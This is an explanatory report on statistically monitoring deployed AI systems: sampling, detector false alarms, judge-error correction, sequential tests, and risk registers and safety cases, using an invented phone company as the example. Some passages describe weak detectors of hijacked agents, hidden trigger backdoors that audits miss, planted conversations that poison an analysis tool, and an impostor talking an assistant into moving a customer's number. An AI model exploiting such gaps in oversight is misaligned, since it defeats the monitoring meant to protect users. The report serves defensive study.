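To tell a real rise in risk from chance, a company has to decide beforehand how large a rise matters and how many false alarms it will accept, and then check enough cases. Small counts are easy to misread. Suppose staff at the invented phone company read 500 randomly chosen conversations a week and usually find harmful advice in about 5 of them, a rate of 1 per cent. One week they find 9. Even if the true rate were still 1 per cent, chance alone would produce 9 or more in about one week out of fifteen.

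### Four signals and their biases

Reading a random sample is one of four main ways to get a signal from a live system.

| Signal | Strength | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read a random sample | Represents all recorded conversations | Misses rare harms, and errors that the reader can't recognise |
| A detector flags conversations | Covers all the traffic quickly | Counts whatever the detector reacts to, so it shifts when the detector changes |
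| Staff rerun a fixed test | Compares like with like | Leaves out new users, tools and attacks |
| Users report problems | Reveals harm that people noticed | Undercounts, and shifts with how easy it is to report |

The bias in user reports can be large. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates the daily share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Over more than a year, that share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some users want the content and don't report it. AI assistants have the same problem, since a fraudster who gets help with a scam has no reason to report it.

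Comparing the signals can help explain a change. If reports double while the rate of problems in the random sample stays the same, reporting may have become easier. If only the automated flags rise, staff should check whether someone has updated the detector.

### What a clean sample rules out

If a harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random conversations contain no case of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1 per cent and *n* is 3,000, that chance is about 5 per cent. So if reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no case of the harm, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about 0.1 per cent. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of conversations read, provided none contains the harm.

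For a service with 10 million conversations a day, an upper limit of 0.1 per cent still allows for 10,000 harmful ones. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, or 100 a day, reviewers would need to read 300,000 conversations and find none harmful. At three minutes each, that would take 15,000 hours.

Finding one failure doesn't establish its probability either, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. If one conversation in a sample of 3,000 is harmful, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. Similarly, red teams can show that an attack works without showing how often anyone will use it.

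Reviewers can find more cases by sampling more heavily from conversations that a risk score marks as suspicious. If a harmful conversation was ten times as likely as usual to be chosen, they count it as a tenth of a case. At Pinterest, this kind of sampling raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Dobi and colleagues also give every item some chance of selection, so the estimate can include harms that the risk score misses.

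But the estimate may be imprecise about harm that the detector misses. Suppose the detector marks 100,000 of the day's 10 million conversations as suspicious, and staff read 1,500 of those and 1,500 of the rest. They find 30 harmful conversations in the first group, which suggests about 2,000 in all, and none in the second. By the rule of three, the second group could still contain nearly 20,000, so the company has a good estimate only of the harm its detector recognises. Relying too heavily on the risk score to choose the sample also makes the overall estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a moderate emphasis on risky items narrowed the margin of error by about 46 per cent, but an extreme emphasis made it 2.9 times as wide as the moderate one did.

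A developer can also extrapolate from a small test to a larger number of queries, even if the test produces no failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny. The highest probability they find rises predictably as they test more queries, so they can forecast the highest probability among up to about a thousand times as many. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the test queries resemble real ones.

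### Why most flags can be false

Automated detectors can check every conversation, but when misuse is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations involves misuse, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Ten million conversations would then include 100 cases of misuse. The detector would flag 95 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would involve misuse.

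Real detectors are often less accurate than this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents under an attacker's control. One scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above other activity, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2 per cent of the agents' runs were attacks, and about 250 if 0.1 per cent were.

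A detector's false alarm rate also depends on which harmless runs it is tested on. The same detector flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7 per cent of those chosen because they were hard to classify. A supplier can therefore make its detector look better by testing it on easy cases. A simple detector based on word frequencies did much better in the comparison, and at a 2 per cent attack rate more than half of its alerts were correct.

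*HALLMARK* (2026) found the same difficulty in checking whether citations are genuine. If 2 per cent of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged as false would be genuine.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If another detector were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first's, it would keep about 90 of the 95 true flags and only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. But two detectors are likely to make mistakes on some of the same conversations. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Another detector could easily make the same mistake with talk of weapons and damage.

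The total number of flags is also a poor indicator of change. If misuse doubled from 100 to 200 cases a day, the detector would raise about 95 more flags on top of the usual 10,095, but the daily total typically varies by about 100 by chance alone. The increase would be detectable in a month of data, but only if the false-alarm rate stayed almost exactly the same. If that rate rose from 0.1 to 0.101 per cent, perhaps because a new game became popular, it would add about 100 flags a day and look the same as a doubling of misuse.

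### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Many companies now have a language model judge the outputs of another. They can correct the resulting rate if they know how often the judge is wrong. Let *r* be the share of harmful items that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. If the true rate of harm is *p*, then

*observed rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)*

and solving for *p* gives

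*true rate = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)*

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. Suppose the phone company's judge catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If it flags 1.89 per cent of a random sample of answers, the true rate of harmful answers is (1.89 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 1 per cent. Without the correction, the company would estimate the rate at almost twice its true value.

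The company has to measure *r* and *f* by having people label some of the items the judge labels, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Those items should come from the system's own traffic, because a judge that does well on textbook cases may do worse on real ones.

For very rare harms, the correction requires an impractically precise value of the false-alarm rate, *f*. In the misuse example, the detector flags 0.10095 per cent of conversations, and subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent leaves only 0.00095 percentage points. If the company had measured *f* as 0.101 per cent, the formula would give a negative amount of misuse. To measure *f* to within 0.001 percentage points, the company would need about 38 million conversations known to be harmless.

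A weak judge makes the corrected estimate less precise even when harm is common. The formula divides by *r* − *f*, so if that difference is 0.3 instead of 0.9, the margin of error is about three times as wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against using the correction indiscriminately.

A change in the judge can also look like a rise in harm. Suppose an update makes the phone company's judge stricter, so that it catches 95 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. The judge now flags 2.93 per cent of the sample, and the formula, if it still uses the judge's old error rates, puts the true rate at 2.2 per cent. That is more than double the earlier estimate, though the assistant hasn't changed.

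Dobi and colleagues report that changes in the judge model's decisions and in the mix of topics often move Pinterest's daily figure more than sampling error does, so labelling more items would not help in those cases. To guard against changes in the judge, Pinterest keeps it on a fixed model version when it can and has people check a random part of the sample. When the measured rate jumps, staff run the judge again on the same items and send the ones that most affect the rate to experts before accepting the rise as real.

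### The trouble with checking every week

Even with perfect labels, a company that tests for a rise in risk every week will eventually get a false alarm. When risk hasn't changed, a test at the 5 per cent level still has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent. The company would get two or three a year on average, and its staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

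One way to limit false alarms is to make each weekly test stricter. Testing at about the 0.1 per cent level would keep the chance of a false alarm over a year below 5 per cent. But it would then take a much larger rise to raise an alarm, and each test would still use only that week's data. A rate that stayed slightly too high for three months might therefore go undetected.

Adding each week's data to the total and repeating an ordinary test doesn't solve the problem either. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a limit meant to give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. The limit worked when they checked only once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they checked after every new result, the chance of having had a false alarm soon rose above 10 per cent and kept growing.

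### A test that allows constant watching

A *sequential test* keeps a running score of the evidence and remains valid however often anyone looks. Suppose the phone company can tolerate harmful advice in 1 per cent of conversations and wants to know if the rate reaches 2 per cent. Staff check randomly chosen conversations one at a time and follow four rules:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. Multiply it by 2 for each harmful conversation.
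3. Multiply it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, for each harmless one.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of an outcome (harmful or harmless) at a rate of 2 per cent, divided by its probability at 1 per cent. A harmful conversation therefore doubles the score, while a harmless one multiplies it by 98/99, a slight reduction. Five harmful conversations among the first 50 would be enough for an alarm, because they would raise the score to 32 and the 45 harmless ones would reduce it only to just over 20.

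**False alarms stay rare.** If the true rate is 1 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1. The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and its average stays at 1 however long the game lasts. Suppose every gambler stops on reaching 20. If more than 5 per cent of them got there, they alone would bring the average above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game where nobody can fall below zero. The chance of the score ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, even if the company keeps checking for years. This is called Ville's inequality. If the true rate is below 1 per cent, the average multiplier is below 1 and a false alarm is even less likely.

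If the true rate has risen to 2 per cent, the score tends to grow until it sets off the alarm. Logarithms make it easier to estimate how long this takes, because they turn the multiplications into additions. Each conversation adds on average 0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99), or about 0.0039, to the logarithm of the score. The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.0039 gives roughly 770 conversations. The actual average is nearer 830, because the last doubling usually carries the score past 20. At 500 conversations a week, that takes about twelve days.

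This compares well with a conventional test that analyses the data only once, which would need roughly 800 conversations to have an 80 per cent chance of catching the same rise and would not let staff check the result early.

Larger rises trigger the alarm sooner, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method. If the rate rose to 5 per cent, the phone company would need only about 130 conversations to detect the change. But if it rose to 1.4 per cent, the score would tend to fall and the alarm might never sound. So the company has to choose multipliers that suit the smallest rise it wants to detect.

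Increases in rare harms remain difficult to detect, because it takes about 16 harmful cases on average to recognise a doubling, whatever the starting rate. If a harm went from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations, staff would need to check almost 800,000 conversations.

A long quiet period also makes the test slower. After 1,000 conversations at the tolerable rate, the score has typically fallen to about 0.04. If the rate then doubles, the score has to rise from that low value, so the alarm takes about 1,600 conversations instead of 830. The company can avoid this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

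Resetting the score means it will eventually reach 20 by luck. Podkopaev and Ramdas explain that the guarantee then covers the average time before a false alarm. With the alarm at 20, the guaranteed minimum for that average is only 20 conversations, though the actual average is longer. With the alarm at 10,000, the average is at least 10,000 conversations, or 20 weeks of reading, but the company would need about 2,400 conversations, or five weeks, to catch a doubling.

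All these guarantees depend on one result not influencing the next. If a single fraudster starts ten conversations and all of them enter the sample, that person doubles the score ten times. Choosing customers at random, and then one conversation from each, would prevent this.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) used real forecasting data to test alarms designed to stay valid at every moment. The data broke the alarms' assumptions, and the alarms sounded in all 135 runs, whatever threshold the researchers tried. The study recommends counting how often the installed alarm sounds when nothing is wrong. The automatic response to the alarms did the damage in this case, so it is safer if the first response is cheap and easy to reverse, such as having staff read more conversations.

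### How such tests perform on real models

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to ignore changes that do no harm. Before release, the developer measures the model's error rate on labelled data and calculates a cautious upper limit on it. After release, the test tracks a lower limit on the model's average error rate so far, and raises an alarm once that lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

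Researchers trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then fed it distorted images in batches of 50. They set the tolerance at a 10-point rise in errors. Only one distortion, shifting the digits, consistently set off the alarm, although it looked the mildest to the human eye. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would also have sounded the alarm for harmless distortions.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for using formal statistical tests to monitor medical AI. It cites a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. It proposes testing first whether the data have changed, then whether the model performs worse, and then which patients are affected.

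The first test has to cover several kinds of drift. In a hospital, the patients may get older, a disease may become more common, or the same symptoms may come to mean something different. A test that looks only at patients' data can miss the last kind because the symptoms look the same, so detecting it requires correct diagnoses. Dolin and colleagues present a framework and a list of open problems, but they report no new trial in hospitals. They also leave out language models, whose varied answers and changing prompts make monitoring harder.

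*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies a sequential test to language models. The method gives the same prompts to an original model and a possibly altered one, scores the answers for a trait such as toxicity, and bets on telling the two sets of scores apart. If the bets keep winning, the models probably differ. The researchers removed the safety training from three models to different degrees. With up to 2,000 answers per test, they detected even the slightest alterations to Llama 3 almost 80 per cent of the time, while false alarms stayed below 5 per cent.

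The test needs only ordinary access to a model, so the phone company could use it to look for unannounced updates. The company would have to save the old model's answers in advance, in case the developer withdrew that model. But Richter and colleagues say their test is not suited to very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only after a particular phrase. Few ordinary prompts would contain the phrase.

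Human labels are expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few of them with many from an automated judge. The simplest version takes the error rate the judge finds in a large sample and adjusts it by the difference between the human and judge rates on a small one. If the judge finds 3 per cent of the large sample harmful, and finds 4 per cent of the small sample harmful where people find 2, the estimate is 3 − (4 − 2) = 1 per cent. The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the judge is, because the human labels correct the judge's errors.

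They tried this on a language model that answered questions, with one human label and fifteen unlabelled answers for the judge at each step. They began adding harder questions at step 200, and by step 280 the average error rate had crossed the limit. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. The combined method with a judge of middling quality raised it at about step 500, shortening the delay by only about an eighth. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450. Much of the remaining delay comes from averaging over the whole history, because the 200 good steps offset the first bad ones.

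Other recent work applies similar mathematics on different timescales. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a test that checks a single task step by step and can raise an alarm before the model finishes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a method that lets an auditor choose each new test case in light of earlier results and stop at any time. The auditor can therefore follow up a suspicious answer without invalidating the statistics.

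*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a fixed baseline will stop being a sensible comparison for agents that learn or face attackers who adapt. If the phone company lets its assistant handle more difficult requests, the share of bad answers may rise even as the assistant improves. The company would then need a new baseline, or separate ones for easy and difficult requests.

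### Hidden groups and late answers

Averages can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose harmful advice rises from 1 to 5 per cent among the tenth of the phone company's customers who write in a second language, and stays at 1 per cent for everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 1.4 per cent, and the sequential test will probably never raise an alarm at that rate. A separate score for those customers would usually reach 20 after about 130 of their conversations.

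Scoring many groups separately brings back the problem of repeated tests. With 20 groups and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64 per cent. Raising the alarm level for each group from 20 to 400 would keep that overall chance below 5 per cent, but it would then take about 250 conversations to detect a rise in risk to 5 per cent in one group.

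The correct answers may also arrive late, as they do for the assistant's contract recommendations. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can use late answers, but it cannot raise an alarm about conversations whose outcomes are not yet known. If the company needs 60 days to verify advice, it will not confirm the first errors from a fault that begins on 1 June until around the end of July.

Uneven delays in recording results can also cause false alarms. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations in its first week and 10 are wrong, which is the tolerable rate. Five customers complain within days, but the company won't count a recommendation as right until 60 days have passed without a complaint. If staff enter each result as soon as they have it, the score doubles five times and reaches 32, setting off the alarm, before any harmless case can reduce it. To avoid this, the company should enter every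 result, good or bad, 60 days after the recommendation, though it can still deal with complaints at once.

Dolin and colleagues discuss substituting an earlier outcome, such as whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days instead of 90. The phone company could track whether customers ask about the same contract again within a week. This would make the test faster, but the company would have to keep checking that the earlier outcome still predicted the final one.

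### Looking for patterns without reading the chats

The tests so far require somebody to name the harm in advance. Usage analysis can help find harms that nobody thought to look for. Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising groups of conversations, helped staff find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. None of the individual conversations broke the rules, so a detector that judged them one at a time could have passed them all. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 per cent in the right categories.

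The tool can also check other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning conversations were, then compared each group's average rating with how often the safety classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The two measures agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often missed, for example, sexually explicit material that users asked to have translated. Because the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, the comparison could not reveal mistakes that both systems made.

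In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside institutions design studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, and ran it on about 250,000 conversations for each. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the coding assistant over a period that included a model release, so that it could compare usage before and after.

A sample of that size works well for common uses. But if a kind of misuse occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, the sample will contain only two or three cases, and the privacy rules discard very small groups. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and can trace results to accounts, which makes rare misuse easier to find but gives users less privacy. Outsiders can also tamper with the tool's data by planting conversations, as Annamalai and colleagues did in their attack.

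Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent. It also covers only people's conversations with the model, not what they do afterwards.

### Harms that leave no trace

No statistical test can find a harm that leaves no trace in the data. Suppose a fraudster asks a phone company's assistant how it words its messages about overdue bills, gets an accurate answer, and uses it to cheat people by text message. The log contains only one conversation, which looks harmless. Neither a random sample, a perfect judge nor a sequential test would flag it, and the log wouldn't show how many people the fraudster had cheated.

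Checking more conversations would not help, because they don't contain the missing information. The company could call a random sample of customers two months later and ask what happened after they took the assistant's advice. That would uncover some of the bad contracts that nobody complained about, but it would still miss the fraudster's victims who use another phone company.

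## What would one scheme for a system's whole life contain?

A single scheme would hold one entry for each way a system could cause harm, and the developer and deployer would keep each entry up to date from planning to retirement. Each entry would list the steps that lead to the harm, indicators for those steps, thresholds with the action to take at each, and the dates and events that require a new assessment. Most of these parts already exist separately, but joining them lets a company notice when several small changes multiply into a large one.

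### A list of harms, step by step

The scheme starts with harms, because a test score means little until somebody has worked out which harm it indicates. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, borrow from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers break each route to an accident into steps and estimate how likely each step is. They want AI developers to begin with the harms already described in the literature and to leave one out only for a documented reason. Open-ended red-teaming follows, to look for harms that nobody has listed.

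In one scenario for the invented phone company, an impostor persuades the assistant that he is a customer, has the customer's number moved to his own SIM card, and uses the bank codes he receives to steal money. Suppose the company now delays each number transfer by a day and texts a warning to the old SIM card. Customers cancel most fraudulent transfers in time, so only 5 per cent end in theft.

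The list should also include harms that occur without a malfunction. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for assessing complete AI systems, separates failures from harms. A safeguard can catch a failure before it hurts anyone, and a system can do harm while working as intended. For example, an assistant that follows its instructions perfectly may still steer customers to a contract that costs them too much.

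Each scenario then needs indicators. Campos and colleagues use *key risk indicators*, which are signs of how large the danger is, and *key control indicators*, which are signs of how well the safeguards work. Most of their risk indicators measure what a model can do, but they also include outside conditions, such as growing use of AI by cybercriminals. It helps to separate capability from exposure, because the developer usually knows more about the first and the deployer about the second. The phone company's entry might look like this:

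| Part of the entry | An impostor takes over a customer's number |
|---|---|
| Capability | Which account changes the assistant can make without a person's approval |
| Exposure | Known attempts a month |
| Safeguard strength | Share of attempts that the identity check stops; share of fraudulent transfers that customers cancel |
| Threshold and action | Above 0.1 expected thefts a month, staff approve every transfer |
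| Next review | 1 March, or sooner after a triggering event |
| Person in charge | Head of fraud prevention |

For a biological weapon, the capability line would list the developer's test results, and the exposure line would list who can access the model and which filters are switched on for them.

### Thresholds that depend on each other

Campos and colleagues point out that a company cannot choose its thresholds independently. Once it has fixed how much risk it will tolerate and how large the danger is, the strength its safeguards need follows. For the impostor scenario, the connection is

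*expected thefts = attempts × share that get past the identity check × chance of theft from each success*

If the company tolerates 0.1 thefts a month and faces 200 attempts a month, and each attempt that gets past the check has a 5 per cent chance of ending in theft, the check must stop 99 per cent of attempts. At 400 attempts, it must stop 99.5 per cent. If the company dropped the one-day delay and half of the successful attempts ended in theft, the check would have to stop 99.9 per cent even at 200 attempts. A fixed 99 per cent requirement can therefore become wrong when the other figures change.

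Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60 per cent on a test of hacking skill, its developer must maintain a stated level of computer security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. If the developer cannot reach that level, development stops until it can. Campos and colleagues would have developers do most of this work before the final training run, since strong security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as release approaches.

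They concede that it is still hard to connect a test score to a probability of damage, so the 1 per cent in such a rule would rest largely on expert judgment. Setting the tolerance is also difficult. In US aviation the regulator sets it at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but in early 2025 Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had stated a tolerance as a probability of a given harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, includes risk and control indicators among its criteria for judging what developers have promised.

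### How two modest changes make a sixfold rise

If there are 200 attempts a month, the check stops 99 per cent of them, and each success has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a theft, the company should expect 200 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1 thefts a month, or one every ten months. Suppose a fraud script then spreads online and attempts double to 400. In the same month, the developer's update makes the model slightly easier to persuade, and the check now stops 97 per cent. Expected thefts rise to 400 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.6 a month, or one about every seven weeks.

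The fraud team's dashboard shows that attempts have doubled, which may not worry anyone if the check stops nearly all of them. The dashboard of the team that tests the assistant shows that the share of attempts stopped has slipped from 99 to 97 per cent. The teams have to combine these figures to see that expected thefts have risen sixfold, because there are twice as many attempts and the share that gets through has tripled. Plotting the share that gets through, instead of the share stopped, would make the tripling easier to see even if the teams never combined their figures.

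Separate thresholds can miss a large rise in risk. If the fraud team raises an alarm above 500 attempts and the testing team raises one when the check stops less than 96 per cent of attempts, neither will react to 490 attempts and a check that stops 96.1 per cent. Expected thefts would then be almost ten times the original figure.

The calculation can give the company a warning before there is a victim. If the company waited for thefts to rise instead, then at 0.6 a month it would have a 55 per cent chance of seeing none in the first month and a 17 per cent chance of seeing none in the first three.

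The comparison is only as reliable as its counts. The company saw 2 successes in 200 attempts and then 12 in 400, and a gap that large would occur by chance more than 10% of the time even if the check had not changed. Before doing anything expensive, staff should run a large number of planned attacks against the new version or apply a sequential test. The counts also leave out impostors nobody noticed, who belong in both the attempts and the successes, so the true share that gets through is probably higher than the measured one.

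The 5 per cent chance of theft may be little better than a guess. If the true chance were 1 per cent, the expected figure would have risen from 0.02 to 0.12, and if it were 20 per cent, from 0.4 to 2.4. But the rise is sixfold in every case, as long as the chance of theft stays the same. A scheme like this can therefore be much better at showing that risk has changed than at showing how large it is.

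### When old evidence stops counting

Srivastava would attach three things to every piece of evidence: the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date, and a list of what it depends on. When something changes, only the results that depend on it lapse. Applied to the phone company, that might work as follows:

| Event | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How often impostors persuade the assistant; how often it misstates bills | How often customers cancel fraudulent transfers |
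| New tool | The list of scenarios and the possible size of each loss | Billing accuracy, if the tool has nothing to do with bills |
| New user group | Error rates for that group, and whether its members understand the warnings | Results for existing customers |
| Incident | Every estimate on the route that led to the harm | Estimates for scenarios that share no safeguard with it |

Listing what each test result depends on lets a company repeat only the tests a change affects, which costs less than repeating them all. A company that has to repeat every test after every change will soon start skipping some. But people can list only the dependencies they know about. When Anthropic told its coding assistant to keep answers short, few would have listed coding ability as depending on that instruction. Running a small, broad set of tests after every change would guard against this. The expiry dates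 would be a backup for when the developer changes the model without telling the phone company.

Srivastava's method is a specification, illustrated with an invented example of an assistant that grants refunds. He says nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes a maintenance phase that lasts as long as the system is in use, during which staff may have to return to an earlier phase because of something they find. For example, if a near miss reveals a way of stealing numbers that is not on the phone company's list, staff have to add a scenario for it, with its own indicators and thresholds, rather than just adjust the filter.

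All this belongs in one record. Campos and colleagues propose a *risk register* that lists, for each risk, the person responsible, the level of risk before and after safeguards, both sets of indicators, the rules that connect them and a plan of action. They designed it for a developer's own employees. For the register to cover a system's whole life, the developer would have to pass on the relevant entries with the model, including its test results, the version it tested, the safeguards that were on and the risks it knows remain. The phone company would add its tools, its count of attempts and its incidents.

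The phone company would also send figures back to the developer. If 3 per cent of impostors got through after an update, the developer could compare that rate with its own test results and might find the same fault at other customers. Totals and version numbers would usually be enough, so neither firm would have to share its conversations or training methods. Both should keep superseded entries, including old thresholds.

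### An argument that changes with the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument for why a system is safe enough, which a record of measurements doesn't provide. OpenAI wants developers to produce one before continuing some kinds of training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In such industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and revise it until they retire the system.

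Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have dropped much of the method behind it. Many AI safety cases focus on release and argue that the system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the case for its safety. An AI safety case that followed this approach would include choices about training data and methods, and plans for monitoring and retirement.

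For the phone company, the top claim might be that impostors steal fewer than 0.1 numbers a month. Three claims support it, about the number of attempts, the strength of the identity check and the share of transfers that customers cancel. When the check slips to 97 per cent, the second claim fails, and so does the top claim. The evidence about customers is still valid, so readers can see that the identity check has to improve.

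Makers of self-driving cars already have a standard that works this way, UL 4600. It requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show whether the claims in a safety case remain true, and it requires action when they don't. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that people often don't state why a given indicator contributes to safety. They also propose indicators that check the other indicators. The phone company could, for instance, track how many thefts discovered through customers' banks were missing from its own count of attempts.

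Researchers are also working on the upkeep. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes earlier systems in which new evidence strengthens or weakens individual claims, and a method for finding which parts of an argument an update affects. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which draws on 112 studies, explains that AI needs this upkeep more than aircraft do because manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, while developers keep retraining AI systems and connecting them to new tools.

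Safety cases can become what engineers call "paper safety", where staff write the document to get approval and then don't use it. Feakins and colleagues discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases are bad for developers' reasoning and would rather developers just collected evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That fairly describes good practice, but a developer who needs approval still has a reason to choose favourable evidence. Selecting evidence this way would be harder if developers wrote down beforehand which result would defeat each claim.

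### Can one level describe the risk?

A record that ended in a single risk level would be convenient for directors, customers and regulators. There are several ways to produce one, and each leaves out different information.

The simplest part of such a scheme would be sorting systems into *tiers*. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that includes an illustrative method of tiering. A bank may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank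 Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, such as whether a decision can be reversed, and notes that a bank may reassess a use whenever it changes materially.

A real strength of these criteria is that they would have moved the phone company's assistant up a tier on the day somebody connected the number-transfer tool, even though no test score had changed. But the sixfold rise in expected thefts would not have changed its tier, because the consequences, the assistant's power to act and the oversight all stayed the same. Tiers like these are suitable for deciding how closely to watch a system, but a company then needs another way to monitor it. The OCC's approach allows for this, since according to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

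Srivastava usefully adds that a system's tier should depend on the harm it could do without its safeguards. If a good identity check moved the assistant into a lower tier, the company might monitor the assistant less often, even though the identity check is what needs monitoring.

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, each usually ranked from 1 to 5. Srivastava forbids multiplying the two ranks to get a score. The ranks show only an order, so their product is meaningless. Suppose likelihood 2 means once a year and 5 means once a day, while severity 2 means a loss of $100 and 5 means $10 million. A $10 million loss once a year (2 × 5) and a $100 loss every day (5 × 2) both score 10, but the first costs $10 million a year and the second $36,500.

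A matrix can also hide change. If one row covers frequencies from once a year to once a month, a change between 0.1 and 0.6 thefts a month leaves the system in the same square.

*Expected loss* avoids the problem by multiplying real quantities. At $20,000 a theft, the expected loss from the impostor scenario rises from $2,000 to $12,000 a month. Losses in the same unit can also be added, so with another $2,000 a month in misstated bills, the total rises from $4,000 to $14,000. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up a vehicle's total risk. The total matters because a system with twenty scenarios, each just within a limit of 0.1 harms a month, would cause about two harms a month.

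But expected loss still treats many small losses and one ruinous failure as equal if they average out the same, and the calculation stops being useful for the gravest harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite, even if a system had only a negligible chance of causing one. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite expected loss, whatever the developer did. British safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth.

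A *profile* gives up the single number and reports each scenario separately, with a range and the source of the estimate. After the sixfold rise, the phone company's might read:

| Scenario | Expected cases a month | Plausible range | Usual loss in each | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misstates a bill | 400 | 110 to 1,020 | $5 | Staff read 2,000 of 200,000 conversations and found 4 cases |
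| An impostor steals a number and then money | 0.6 | 0.1 to 2 | $20,000 | 12 successes in 400 known attempts; the chance of theft from each is a guess of 2 to 10 per cent |
| A fraudster copies the assistant's wording to cheat people by text message | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No data |

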